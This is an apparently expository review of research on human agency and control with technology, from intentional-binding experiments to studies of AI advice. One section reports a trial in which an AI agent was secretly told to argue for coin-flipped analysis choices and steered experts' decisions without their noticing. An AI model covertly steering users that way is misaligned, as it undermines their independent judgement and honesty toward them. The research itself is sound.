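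It is not always clear whether deciding or acting gives a person more agency. One study looked at a game in which one player gave directions and another carried them out. According to the study, agency passed to the player who made the decisions, but the other player's agency also increased because that player could visibly affect the game world. A recruiter who directs an AI agent is like the player who gives directions, so she may have more say over the goal but less contact with the work.

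The distinction between material and experienced agency closely matches the one between actual and felt control. Of the papers reviewed, 80 dealt only with material agency, 46 dealt only with experienced agency, and 33 discussed both and so could compare them. In two papers, electrical stimulation moved people's muscles before they could respond to an event themselves. People felt more agency over the movement when the stimulation was slightly delayed but still came before their own response, even though they had not initiated the movement.

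Agency can also differ between time-scales. Three papers described apparent paradoxes in which people gained agency by restricting it. Some users blocked distracting websites to pursue longer-term goals. People with mild cognitive impairment let someone else veto visits to risky websites because this helped them keep browsing independently for longer. A study lasting an afternoon would record a loss of control in both cases and miss the reason people had accepted it. Forty-one papers discussed both short episodes and longer periods, but most treated one of them only briefly.

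Papers that equated autonomy with independence could count help from others as a loss of autonomy. Others described help as necessary for autonomy, since people with health conditions may rely on family, friends or carers to live as they want. In one study, people felt more agency over their online posts when they saw evidence of other people's activity. A recruiter could benefit more from a colleague who knows how the candidate ranking works than from the freedom to overrule it alone.

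### Self-determination theory

The reviewed papers mentioned self-determination theory most often, in 17 cases. This theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, holds that people have basic psychological needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness (a sense of connection with others). In this theory, people's actions are autonomous when they fit their values. Having a choice makes it easier to find such an action but does not make the action autonomous.

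This view of autonomy resembles the philosophers' test of endorsement and has a similar weakness. A recruiter who agreed with everything her hiring software did could report high autonomy on a questionnaire even if the software made every choice.

Bennett and colleagues found that researchers in human-computer interaction had mostly used self-determination theory's account of basic needs and some standard questionnaires. They recommend using neglected parts of the theory, including organismic integration theory, which concerns how people come to adopt outside values as their own. This could help distinguish a recruiter who has thought about a ranking's criteria and accepted them from one who has merely got used to them. They also discuss METUX, a framework based on self-determination theory that asks designers to consider seven spheres of life, from the interface itself to society. They consider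 METUX too coarse for some purposes because it sorts effects along a single dimension.

*The Shape of Agency* (2024), a paper about designing tools for qualitative data analysis, calls the theory's concepts powerful but objects that they "do not map well to design thinking". It uses personal agency as a guide instead. Its tool offered suggestions for using data visualisation, and researchers decided whether and how to follow them.

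### Why the reviewers want to keep the broad terms

Bennett and colleagues call agency and autonomy umbrella concepts because each covers many phenomena that may not be related. They want the terms to work as boundary objects instead. A boundary object is a concept flexible enough for different communities to adapt to their own needs, but stable enough that they still recognise it as the same concept and can learn from one another. In sustainability research, "resilience" failed to become a boundary object because different communities' understandings of it did not overlap in important ways.

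Bennett and colleagues argue against dropping the broad terms and studying each aspect under its own name, because science makes good use of other umbrella concepts, such as emotion and socio-economic status. They also found that researchers in digital fabrication, internet-connected devices and accessible technology were all asking how to balance deciding and doing when people delegate a task. These groups could have learned from one another, but the reviewers found few papers that built on work outside their own area.

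That example is a good argument for a shared vocabulary, but the reviewers also recognise a drawback of broad terms. Some scholars have suggested that agency is the basis of a person's identity, and a study of how people feel when they press a button can seem important in the same way simply because it is also about "agency". Researchers could avoid much of this confusion by keeping the broad term but naming the particular aspect they studied.

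### The research agenda

Bennett and colleagues first ask researchers to state which aspect of agency or autonomy they are studying and to define it. They offer their four distinctions as a starting point and say that the list is neither definitive nor complete.

The reviewers also want researchers to study several aspects of agency together. It is unclear, for instance, whether control over a short task affects people's agency in the rest of their lives, or whether people respond to control in a laboratory as they would at home. Experiments on felt control often measure intentional binding, a change in how people perceive the timing of an action and its effect. The reviewers suggest adding choices that matter to participants, to see how this measure relates to acting on one's values.

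The review also calls for evidence about outcomes. Many of its 161 papers linked agency to well-being, motivation or a sense of self, but only by citing research from other fields. None compared these outcomes before and after people used a technology, or followed them over the long term. Some studies had people use apps in daily life for several weeks, but did not track them. More agency may make users better off in the long run, but these papers had not tested this.

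The agenda's final concern is that designers could make people feel more in control while reducing their actual control. Bennett and colleagues cite a study of mobile workers whose employer monitored their performance remotely. The workers could schedule their own tasks and make more decisions, but they also took on stress, extra responsibility and unrecorded work, and some skipped toilet breaks. An employer could truthfully say that such an arrangement gives workers more autonomy. The reviewers therefore ask researchers to say whether they are reporting what people feel or what people can do, and who benefits.

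Technologies intended to change their users raise a further problem. One of the reviewed papers described a programme for men who had committed domestic violence, which restricted some of their choices so that they would reconsider their behaviour and take responsibility for it. Even when the aim is one few people would object to, Bennett and colleagues want designers of such technologies to consider which choices they restrict, for how long, and whether the result will fit the user's own long-term values. If it will not, the designers need some other justification for the restrictions.

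### Agency and control in human-AI co-creation

In a later review, *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025) looked at systems people use to make things such as stories, pictures, music and software. They selected 134 papers from 2,799 records published up to August 2024. They found Bennett and colleagues' distinctions insightful but too abstract to help designers decide which controls to build.

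Zhang and colleagues separate agency from control. For them, agency is mainly about intentionally starting an action and experiencing oneself as directing it towards a goal. Control consists of the commands and other mechanisms that people or systems use to carry out their intentions. A novelist who asks an AI for a darker ending exercises agency, and the box where she types the request is a means of control. Control in this sense doesn't guarantee that she affects the outcome, because the AI might ignore her request.

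They describe twelve kinds of control mechanism, three each for the input, action, output and feedback stages. Users can refine a prompt, divide the work between themselves and the AI, edit or reject what it produces, and give feedback that shapes the next version. Some mechanisms only provide information. For example, a display of the AI's step-by-step reasoning may help users spot a mistake, but they still need some way to correct it. Others boost users' confidence in themselves, which could make them feel more in control without giving them any new power.

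Zhang and colleagues ask three questions about decision-making authority that are useful beyond creative work: who holds it, whether it shifts during the work, and how detailed the decisions are. In the recruiter's case, the last question separates choosing one of the ten applicants from deciding what kind the ranking should favour.

The review also classifies the AI's role in the 106 papers that described a system in enough detail. It counts 34 reactive systems, 33 cooperative, 18 passive, 12 semi-active and nine proactive. These numbers are hard to interpret because the review's definitions change. It first describes passive systems as acting only when a user calls on them, but later as subtly influencing how people work together. It describes semi-active systems both as starting actions under certain conditions and as helping when users ask. The passive category could therefore include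 both software that waits for a command and software that quietly influences a group, even though the first leaves people more control.

### Agency in education

*Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that researchers from several disciplines held in Germany in June 2025. It defines human agency as the capacity to act intentionally, make informed choices, exert meaningful control and influence events. It identifies four sources of agency: human oversight of AI, a division of work in which people and AI complement each other, the skills to use AI well, and the relationships and institutions around AI's users.

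Participants considered oversight necessary but insufficient. Monitoring an AI system can require collecting a lot of data about students, and rigid rules can restrict the teachers they are meant to protect. Some automation could increase teachers' agency even if nobody checks every output. For example, if AI writes routine feedback, a teacher might use the time saved to help students act on it, but only if the school lets the teacher decide how to use that time.

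Skills alone may not preserve agency either, because people also have to want to use them. A student who can tell when an AI answer is wrong may still hand it in without reading it. Viberg and colleagues cite a study of AI-assisted professional training in which giving teachers more agency mainly benefited those who were already motivated to improve. A new control may therefore do little for the people who most need it.

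Participants disagreed about whether to demand AI systems that people can understand or to teach people to work with systems they do not understand, though they expected schools to need both approaches. They also debated whether gains in efficiency must reduce human reflection. Settling these disagreements requires evidence about what happens to students and teachers, so the workshop report calls for long-term studies in particular settings.

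### Which parts of the agenda researchers have taken up

At least some later papers define their terms more clearly, as the agenda called for, but researchers have not yet coordinated their definitions. Zhang and colleagues and Viberg and colleagues both define agency, but Viberg and colleagues include meaningful control in it, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat control as separate. Feng and colleagues distinguish an AI agent's autonomy from its agency and note that earlier work often used the terms interchangeably.

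Some researchers have also begun to study different aspects of agency together. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026), participants gave a command to a computer, which then acted for them. The experiment measured both their instinctive sense of agency and their considered judgement of it. It found that participants lacked the instinctive sense, as did earlier studies of people acting with other people. Measuring both is progress, but both measures concern what people feel, so they cannot show whether the feeling matches people's influence on the result.

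Work that connects short interactions with people's longer-term goals is still mostly theoretical. *An Enactivist Approach to Human-Computer Interaction* (2025) argues that the main models of felt agency concentrate on the gap between a person's action and the computer's response. Closing that gap can make a system smooth and responsive, but it may also encourage compulsive use that interferes with the person's longer-term goals. Someone who opens a video app intending to stay for five minutes and stays for two hours may have felt in control of every swipe. The paper proposes a framework for studying such cases. Beacock and colleagues' ethnography of daily chatbot users covers more of people's lives than a laboratory session can.

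The request for long-term evidence remains largely unmet, at least in education, where Viberg and colleagues were still asking for such studies in 2026. There is also little sign of a safeguard against designs that increase only the feeling of control. As early as 2022, *The sense of agency in emerging technologies for human–computer integration* described systems that influence people's decisions without diminishing their sense of agency. One example is an alarm clock that wakes its owner 15 minutes early because bad weather will slow the journey to a meeting. The owner may be grateful, since the alarm helps them arrive on time. But the clock has overridden their decision about when to get up, and a questionnaire about felt control might not detect this.

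### What reviews cannot show

The number of papers on a subject reflects what researchers chose to study, not how important the subject is. More papers considered execution (122) than effects on people's values or identity (24), perhaps because execution is easier to study. A researcher can observe someone completing a task in an hour but may need years to see their values change.

Search terms also affect which studies the reviews find. A study of whether recruiters follow biased recommendations could be highly relevant to human agency, but neither review would find it if it mentioned only "reliance" or "bias". Bennett and colleagues deliberately left out related terms such as "empowerment" and "competence". Zhang and colleagues excluded 95 papers that discussed agency or co-creation in conceptual or ethical terms without describing or evaluating a design. Both reviews also share the field's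 focus on users, so they are likely to miss people who are affected by a system but don't use it, such as the applicant whom the software ranks 11th.

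## Laboratory measurements of the feeling of control

Psychologists have two main ways to measure the feeling of control in experiments. They can ask people directly, usually on a scale from "I did not do it" to "I did it", or infer the feeling from people's perception of time.

The second method relies on intentional binding, which the neuroscientist Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported in 2002. When people deliberately do something that has an effect, they tend to perceive the action and the effect as closer together in time than they really were. When people move involuntarily, the gap tends to seem longer than it was. Many researchers therefore treat stronger binding as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. The method has the advantage of not asking participants whether they were in control, since people may overstate their control when things have gone well.

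### How to calculate a binding score

*I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012) brought this method from neuroscience to human-computer interaction. Participants watched a small clock whose only hand went round once every 2,560 milliseconds (ms). They pressed a button whenever they liked, and a beep followed 250 ms later. They then reported where the hand had been pointing when they pressed the button or, in other trials, when they heard the beep.

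Suppose someone presses the button at 1,000 ms, so the beep comes at 1,250 ms. The table shows the times this person would report, rounded to the nearest millisecond, if they made the average errors in the experiment.

| What the person times | Actual time | Reported time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A press that causes no beep | 1,000 ms | 996 ms | −4 ms |
| A press that causes a beep | 1,000 ms | 1,003 ms | +3 ms |
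| A beep that comes without a press | 1,250 ms | 1,266 ms | +16 ms |
| A beep that the press caused | 1,250 ms | 1,230 ms | −20 ms |

People misjudge the time of an event even when it happens alone, so the binding score is calculated from how much their errors change when a press causes a beep. They judge the press to be 4 ms early when it happens alone and 3 ms late when it causes a beep, so it seems 7 ms later. They judge the beep to be 16 ms late when it happens alone and 20 ms early when they cause it, so it seems 36 ms earlier. The binding score is the sum of the two shifts, 43 ms.

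A single trial gives only one of the four errors, so each participant repeated each measurement 40 times. Even then, the standard deviation of scores between people was 67 ms, more than the average score. Researchers can use binding to compare two designs across a group, but they can learn little from it about how much control a particular person feels.

In a quicker version, called interval estimation, participants estimate the gap between the action and its effect. If the real gap is 400 ms and someone says 380 ms, the error is −20 ms, and researchers treat more negative errors as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. This version suits tasks that keep people's eyes busy, but it cannot show whether the action or the effect seemed to move in time.

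### Input methods and computer assistance

Coyle and colleagues used the clock to compare pressing a button with tapping one's own arm, which a microphone detected. Among the 18 people they analysed, binding averaged 109 ms for the arm and 43 ms for the button. Both actions gave participants the same control over the beep, so the experiment separates what Bennett and colleagues call material and experienced agency. In *Empirical evidence for a diminished sense of agency in speech interfaces*, Limerick, Moore and Coyle (2015) found a weaker sense of agency with voice commands than with a keyboard. A recruiter might therefore feel less in control when she tells an AI agent aloud to invite a candidate than when she clicks a button, though the candidate gets the same email.

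In Coyle and colleagues' second experiment, 24 people moved a mouse pointer to either of two targets, sometimes with software pulling the pointer towards the nearer one. Hitting a target caused a beep, and participants estimated the delay between the two. They underestimated it by 17 ms on average without assistance and by 16 ms with mild assistance. With medium assistance they overestimated it by 10 ms. With high assistance, which carried the pointer to the target even if the hand stopped moving, they overestimated it by 5 ms.

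Coyle and colleagues suggest that software may be able to help people up to a tipping point without reducing their sense of agency. The evidence for this tipping point is thin. The overall difference between the four levels of assistance only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05), and high assistance reduced felt control no more than medium assistance did. The software also hardly ever misidentified the target a person wanted, so the experiment could not show what happens when assistance is wrong.

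### Aircraft automation

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both time estimates and direct ratings in a task closer to real work. Thirteen people at a French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at controlling aircraft, supervised a simulated flight. When another aircraft appeared in the way, avoiding it took three steps: choosing a new heading, entering it and pressing a button to engage it. At the lowest level of automation, the participant did all three. At the second level, the computer chose the heading, and at the third it also entered it, so the participant only pressed the button. At the fourth level, the computer did everything and the participant just watched.

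After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had worked. With each increase in automation, participants judged the delay to be longer and rated themselves as having caused the manoeuvre less. The two measures were strongly negatively correlated within each person (−0.84 on average), although each correlation was based on only four points.

At the third level, the participant is like a recruiter approving a shortlist with one click. Participants pressed the same button with the same effect at the first three levels, but they felt less control when the computer had already made the decision. The feeling of control seems to depend on the work that leads up to an action as well as on the action itself.

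Other explanations are possible. Participants had less to do as automation increased, and a wait can seem longer to someone who is idle. The fourth level is also hard to compare with the others, because participants pressed nothing and instead timed the gap between a signal from the computer and the final message. At the shortest delay, automation made no clear difference to the estimates.

Berberian and colleagues found that the feeling of control declined gradually, whereas Coyle and colleagues suspected a threshold. The tasks may explain the difference, because the autopilot took over whole steps, including the decision, while the mouse software only helped with a movement the participant had already chosen.

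### When a device moves the finger first

In electrical muscle stimulation, electrodes on the skin deliver a current that makes a muscle contract. In *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) used this to make people tap a touchscreen sooner than they could alone. Twelve people tried to tap a target as soon as it appeared. The device moved their ring finger at a random moment, and the participants rated each tap from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

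When the device acted just as the target appeared, ratings of control averaged 1.3. When it acted about 300 ms later, close to people's normal reaction time, ratings averaged 6.8, but the device no longer made anyone faster. Taps that came up to 80 ms sooner than the person's usual reaction were rated 5.1 on average. One participant thought the device had been off during the taps they had rated 7.

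A second experiment with 12 new people tested the 80 ms speed-up. Participants felt more control over these taps than over taps that the device triggered as the target appeared, but less than over taps they made entirely by themselves. The paper's subtitle, "Without Compromising Agency", is therefore too strong. Participants also had to intend the tap themselves to feel in control. When they relaxed and let the device tap for them at the same moment, ratings averaged 1.1. The best timing also varies between people, and differed by more than 120 ms among the 13 participants in the 2025 experiment in *Becoming a Rapid Shooter*.

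Kasahara's participants always wanted to tap, so the device only made them tap sooner. In *Whose touch is this?*, Tajima, Nishida and colleagues (2021) instead had fifteen participants choose between two answers to questions about coloured words by tapping with one hand or the other, while the device pressed either the right or the wrong answer. When person and device pressed the same answer, people felt more control if it was correct. When they pressed different answers, ratings of control depended mainly on which tap came first. People who do well with an AI system's help may likewise overstate their part in the result.

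Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Myo Action*, built a device that waits for an electrical signal in the user's own muscle before it stimulates that muscle. It made reactions about 23 ms faster. Twelve participants then had to tap for a green light and hold still for a red one. The researchers compared the new device with an older design that stimulated participants at a fixed time, regardless of the light's color.

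On red lights, the older design nearly always forced a tap. Participants rated their control at 1.5 out of 7 with that design and 6.1 with the device that waited. On green lights, the ratings were 3.5 and 5.3. The older design reduced felt control even when it did what participants wanted, perhaps because they knew they could not refuse. An AI agent that sends invitations on a schedule, without waiting for the recruiter's approval, could have a similar effect.

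### Giving instructions to a computer

With most software, people give instructions and the software acts for them, rather than moving their muscles. The 2026 experiments in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* studied this kind of interaction with a simple scripted computer, not an AI model. In the second experiment, participants pressed a left or right arrow key, the computer spoke the direction aloud, and a game character moved that way to win or lose points. In other rounds they pressed the space bar and the computer picked the direction at random.

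Participants' time estimates showed binding between the key press and the computer's voice, but not between the voice and the character's movement. Whether they or the computer chose the direction made no difference to binding, but it made a large difference to their ratings. They mostly said that they had caused the movement when they had picked the direction, and that they had not when the computer picked it.

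The ratings therefore reflected a real difference in control that the time estimates did not. The lack of binding for the movement is harder to interpret, because that interval began with the computer's voice and therefore did not cover the whole gap from key press to movement. The analysis also compared each estimate with the average trend across both intervals, so it supports the claim that binding was weaker for the movement more than the claim that there was none.

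The paper recommends that designers encourage people to stop and consider their responsibility for what they tell a computer to do. This might help a recruiter who approves shortlists without thinking, though it would give her no more influence over who is on them.

### What binding measures

In 2012 Coyle and colleagues described binding as a robust measure of the sense of agency, but researchers now dispute whether it reflects people's intentions or only their belief that one event caused another. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) reviews the evidence. One experiment found binding when a machine caused the effect, and others found that voluntary and passive movements did not always differ in binding. If people perceive any cause and effect as closer together in time, binding does not require an intention.

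Nagai, Matsui and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding*, found some support for both views. Forty-eight people judged the timing of a tone that followed a voluntary switch press, a press forced by muscle stimulation, or a tingle without movement. The tone seemed earlier in all three conditions, by 86, 57 and 72 ms respectively. The press seemed significantly later only when it was voluntary, by 36 ms. Nagai and colleagues infer that the shift in the perceived time of the action requires intention as well as causation. However, the 13 ms shift for forced presses narrowly missed significance (p = 0.0503), and they tested whether each shift differed from zero, not whether the two shifts differed from each other.

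The aircraft experiment is difficult to explain by causation alone, since the button had the same effect at three levels of automation. But participants may have believed that the computer's choice of heading did more to avoid the collision than their pressing the button.

The link between binding and conscious experience is also uncertain. Bergström and colleagues (2022), in *Sense of agency and user experience*, say it is unclear whether objective and subjective measures relate to control in the same sense. The two kinds of measure agreed closely in the aircraft experiment but not in a second experiment by Nagai and colleagues, in which 17 people pressed a switch while the device helped at one of six timings. The shift in the action was significant at only one timing, which could be chance, and people rated their control no higher at that timing. Findings about choice also conflict. *What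 is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2022 review, describes an experiment in which people's sense of agency grew with the number of options, whereas Toida cites one in which choice changed ratings but not binding.

A perfect measure of control over an action would still not show whether people feel that a choice was theirs. A magician can steer a spectator towards a particular card while the spectator feels that they chose it freely. Toida argues that researchers should separate this feeling of authorship from the link between an action and its effect. Researchers also need to ask about the feeling carefully, because believing that one made a decision differs from believing that one could have decided otherwise or that nobody steered the decision. The recruiter might be right that she chose whom to hire and could have chosen differently, but wrong that nobody steered her choice.

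### From seconds to years

The longest delay between action and effect in these experiments was 2.25 seconds. An employer may need months to find out whether a new employee is any good, and people cannot judge whether a delay that long felt 40 ms shorter than it was. Binding can therefore apply only to small steps within a long decision, such as clicking "invite" and seeing a confirmation. A supplier could use it to choose between two designs for that button, but the result would not cover the 190 applicants whom the software had already removed.

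Researchers can ask people to rate their feeling of control after any length of time, but the answers also depend on memory and on how things turned out. Tajima's participants gave their ratings moments after tapping, and still gave lower ones after a wrong answer. A recruiter looking back on a year of hiring has much more time to take credit for the successes and blame the software for the failures.

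Results measured over seconds also do not establish how much control people feel over years. A recruiter could feel a small loss of control each time she accepts a suggestion and still feel, at the end of the year, that she built the team she wanted. In most of these experiments, the researchers also set the goal, such as tapping a target, avoiding other aircraft or collecting points, and measured how people felt about pursuing it. Over months of work with an AI system, the goal itself may change, which such a measure would not detect.

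## Experiments on whether people or their AI advisers settle a decision

Ratings and time estimates can show whether people feel a decision was theirs. To test whether they or their AI advisers settled it, researchers need to change the advice and see whether the decision changes too. Wilson and colleagues did this with simulated hiring recommendations. A trial from October 2026 gave professionals a longer task in their own specialty and an AI agent they could question.

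### Fifty analysts and a coin

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect. Each spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic, which ran the trial. The client was a fictional farming cooperative deciding whether to extend an advisory service to all its farms or close it. The board wanted the service to raise productivity by about 3–4% but had not said how to measure productivity, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026).

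Participants therefore had to make four choices about the analysis before recommending anything. Turner (2026) describes the options in *AI advice and expert judgment*.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating cost |
| Method | Compare how farms changed over time (difference-in-differences) | Compare farms' levels of output, adjusting for other differences |
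| Farms covered | Only those enrolled in the service | The cooperative's full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms that produce more count for more |
| Recommendation | Extend the service | Close it |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. For each decision by each participant, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, the agent had hidden instructions to argue for the assigned option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know that the agent had an assigned preference.

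### Measuring influence without a right answer

Researchers cannot measure overreliance here, because neither option is wrong. They can instead compare how often participants match the agent's preference with 50%, the rate expected if the agent had no influence. A fair coin decides which option the agent favours, so this rate holds whatever participants prefer themselves. For example, suppose 80% of analysts would choose yield per hectare if left alone. With an agent that had no influence, 80% would match its preference when it favoured that measure and 20% when it favoured the alternative. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 50%.

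On the four analytical decisions, participants went with the agent's preferred option 86% of the time. Suppose that participants always follow the agent in a share *d* of decisions and ignore it in the rest, where they match it half the time by chance. The total share of matches is then:

*d* + 0.5(1 − *d*) = 0.5 + 0.5*d* = 0.86, so *d* = 0.72.

On this model, the agent settled 72 of every 100 decisions. Another 14 matched the agent's preference by luck, and 14 went against it. The figure of 72 matches the trial's main result, which was that participants were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. With a fair coin, each figure can be calculated from the other, so the match checks the arithmetic but adds no further evidence.

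The calculation estimates how many decisions would have changed if the coin had landed the other way, but it cannot show why. The figure would be the same whether participants accepted the agent's preference without thinking or considered its argument, found it sound and agreed. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants "were persuaded or went along". The model also does not show whether a few people always followed the agent or everyone followed it most of the time.

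Participants in this trial seldom heard the equally good argument for the other option, so being persuaded by a good argument was weaker evidence of judgement than it usually is. They could have had a good reason for every choice and still have let the coin decide the outcome. KIberblick reports that the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might disagree with it. In 77% of decisions it stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many participants probably had no opinion to give up.

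Participants who did take a side dropped it 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them. This was 53 points more often than when the agent agreed, which implies that about 7% would have changed their minds anyway. The 53 points are directly comparable to the 72 points for all decisions, because both measure how much the agent's preference changed the final choice. The agent's influence was therefore smaller, though still large, when people had already taken a side. Commitment itself may not explain the difference, because people who commit early may also be more confident or better informed.

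### How early choices shaped the recommendation

The agent had much less direct influence on the final recommendation. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option when the agent favoured it, but this result was statistically uncertain (p = 0.069). The data are compatible with no effect and with one about twice as large. The agent's preference also made participants 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate, but the evidence for this was weaker still (p = 0.110).

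People did not clearly keep control of the most important decision, which was whether to recommend extending or closing the service. The agent's assigned preferences on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of these recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating with new participants, but the mechanism is plausible. Each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3–4%. If one measure of productivity gave a gain of 5% and the other gave 2%, the choice of measure would almost entirely determine the recommendation.

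The recruiter could be in a similar position. Suppose an AI agent persuades her to compare applicants by years in similar jobs, ignore experience from before a career break and weight certificates heavily. Those three criteria might leave only one strong candidate, so the agent could then stay silent while she chose whom to hire.

### What the analysts said about their choices

After the task, 52% of participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. This is limited evidence of self-deception, because the other 48% gave the agent at least equal credit and the question was about the recommendation, on which the agent had little or no direct influence. Participants could have been right that they had made the recommendation without realising how far the agent had determined the choices behind it. KIberblick also reports that nobody suspected the agent's preferences were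 assigned, and that participants who always followed those preferences were as confident as everyone else.

In justifying their choices, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. This omission need not be dishonest, since few people explaining why every farm should count equally would add where they first heard the argument. But a manager who read the explanation would probably take it for independent judgement, and could not tell that the analyst might have defended the opposite choice if the coin toss had made the agent argue for it.

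People misreported what had influenced them long before AI agents existed. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed the estate agents as much as they swayed students. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and credited their own judgement.

Records of work with AI have a related weakness, since they can show who stated a decision but not whether different advice would have changed it. This limits what can be concluded from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which used an AI classifier to analyze about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and credited users with about 70% of the decisions on what to do.

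### How far the trial's results extend

A trial of fifty people is large enough to establish a 72-point effect but too small to estimate a 17-point effect precisely. It is also too small to show who resists an agent's influence. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably change that influence, but a trial of this size could easily miss a moderate difference between novices and experts.

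The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had begun. Registering late weakens the safeguard against choosing an analysis to suit the results. The main result is too large for such a choice to explain, so the late registration matters mainly for the borderline results.

The setting may have encouraged deference. Participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had two years or less of professional experience in analysis. They also had no real client to answer to. An analyst who had worked with the cooperative for ten years might already know how its board thought about productivity, and so need the agent's opinion less.

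The most important limitation is that the agent was instructed to argue for one side, whereas an ordinary agent might lay out both options. But ordinary agents still favor some options over others. Without an assigned side, the agent in this trial chose the same five options in 91% of runs, which could matter a great deal when many people share one adviser. Agents vary more on other tasks. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) found that OpenAI's Codex used as wide a range of methods as teams of human analysts, and that Claude Code used a considerably wider one. In that study, changing the prompt could greatly alter an agent's verdict while barely changing its estimates. A person who reads only the conclusion would therefore miss much of the effect of the agent's instructions.

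### Cognitive surrender

Psychologists have also tested deference on problems that do have right answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberation. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

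Participants could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 points higher than without AI when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Summaries of the research differ on how often people accepted wrong answers. *Cognitive Surrender* (Osmani, 2026) gives 73%, and *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* (Constantin, 2026) gives 80%. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even when it misled them.

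The experiments record people's answers but not whether they checked the assistant's reasoning, so someone who checked and missed the mistake would look the same as someone who never checked. For puzzles like these, it is more likely that people never checked, since anyone who adds up the prices of the bat and the ball can see that 10 cents is wrong.

It is less clear that people were unwise to use the assistant. Let *p* be the probability that the assistant is right. On the figures above, access to it raises average accuracy if 25*p* is greater than 15(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above 37.5%. Most people would correctly expect a current AI model to solve short puzzles far more often than that. Errors were deliberately made unusually common in the experiment so that they could be studied. Although the results show that people would miss many of an AI's mistakes, they don't show that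 people would do better without it.

People can also decline to answer, and AI advice seems to make them forget this option. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say “I don't know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked difficult questions designed so that the AI's advice would be wrong. With access to AI, "I don't know" fell from 44% of responses to 3%, and accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, according to *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026). The drop in accuracy is weak evidence about everyday use, because the advice was always wrong. It is more worrying that people almost stopped saying "I don't know". A recruiter who cannot tell which of two applicants is better might normally arrange another interview, but a ranking gives her an answer before she has decided whether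 she knows enough to choose.

### Predictions that change people's choices

An AI system may influence a decision without giving any advice. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (March 2026), Naito and Shirado gave participants a choice based on Newcomb's paradox, a problem in decision theory. Participants could take both of two boxes or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Participants knew that the contents could no longer change, so taking both boxes would always pay $1 more than taking Box B alone.

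In the first study, 26 of 100 people left the guaranteed dollar behind when a random wheel had supposedly determined the box's contents, compared with 41 of 100 when an AI had supposedly predicted their choice. In a second study with 601 people, about 15% left it with a random mechanism and 42–45% with an AI. The AI made no predictions in any of these experiments, and nobody told participants that it was accurate. The headline figure of over 40% somewhat overstates how many people treated AI as an authority on their behaviour, because some people leave the dollar however the box is filled. The mention of AI accounts for 15 percentage points in the first study and 27 to 30 in the second.

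About 43% of participants in the AI conditions gave up $1. If Box B was empty, taking both boxes would have paid $1, so this lowered average earnings by about 43%. If Box B was full, taking both would have paid $4, so it lowered average earnings by about 11%.

Leaving the dollar can be rational if, as some philosophers argue, people should treat their own choice as evidence of what a good predictor has already foreseen. If the predictor's accuracy is *p*, taking only Box B is then worth 3*p* dollars on average and taking both is worth *p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 3*p*, so taking only Box B is better when *p* is above two-thirds. Participants put the AI's accuracy at about 62–63% on average, which is too low to justify leaving the dollar even on this reasoning. Some individuals may have rated it higher, but people who left the dollar and people who took it gave similar estimates.

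Predictions from human experts also have this effect. Another 303 people read three scenarios with the same structure, including one about a job interview. They chose the equivalent of Box B alone in 10.6% of cases without a prediction, 26.7% with an AI prediction and 36.6% with a human expert's prediction. Part of the effect may therefore come from an old habit of respecting authority, which people now extend to software.

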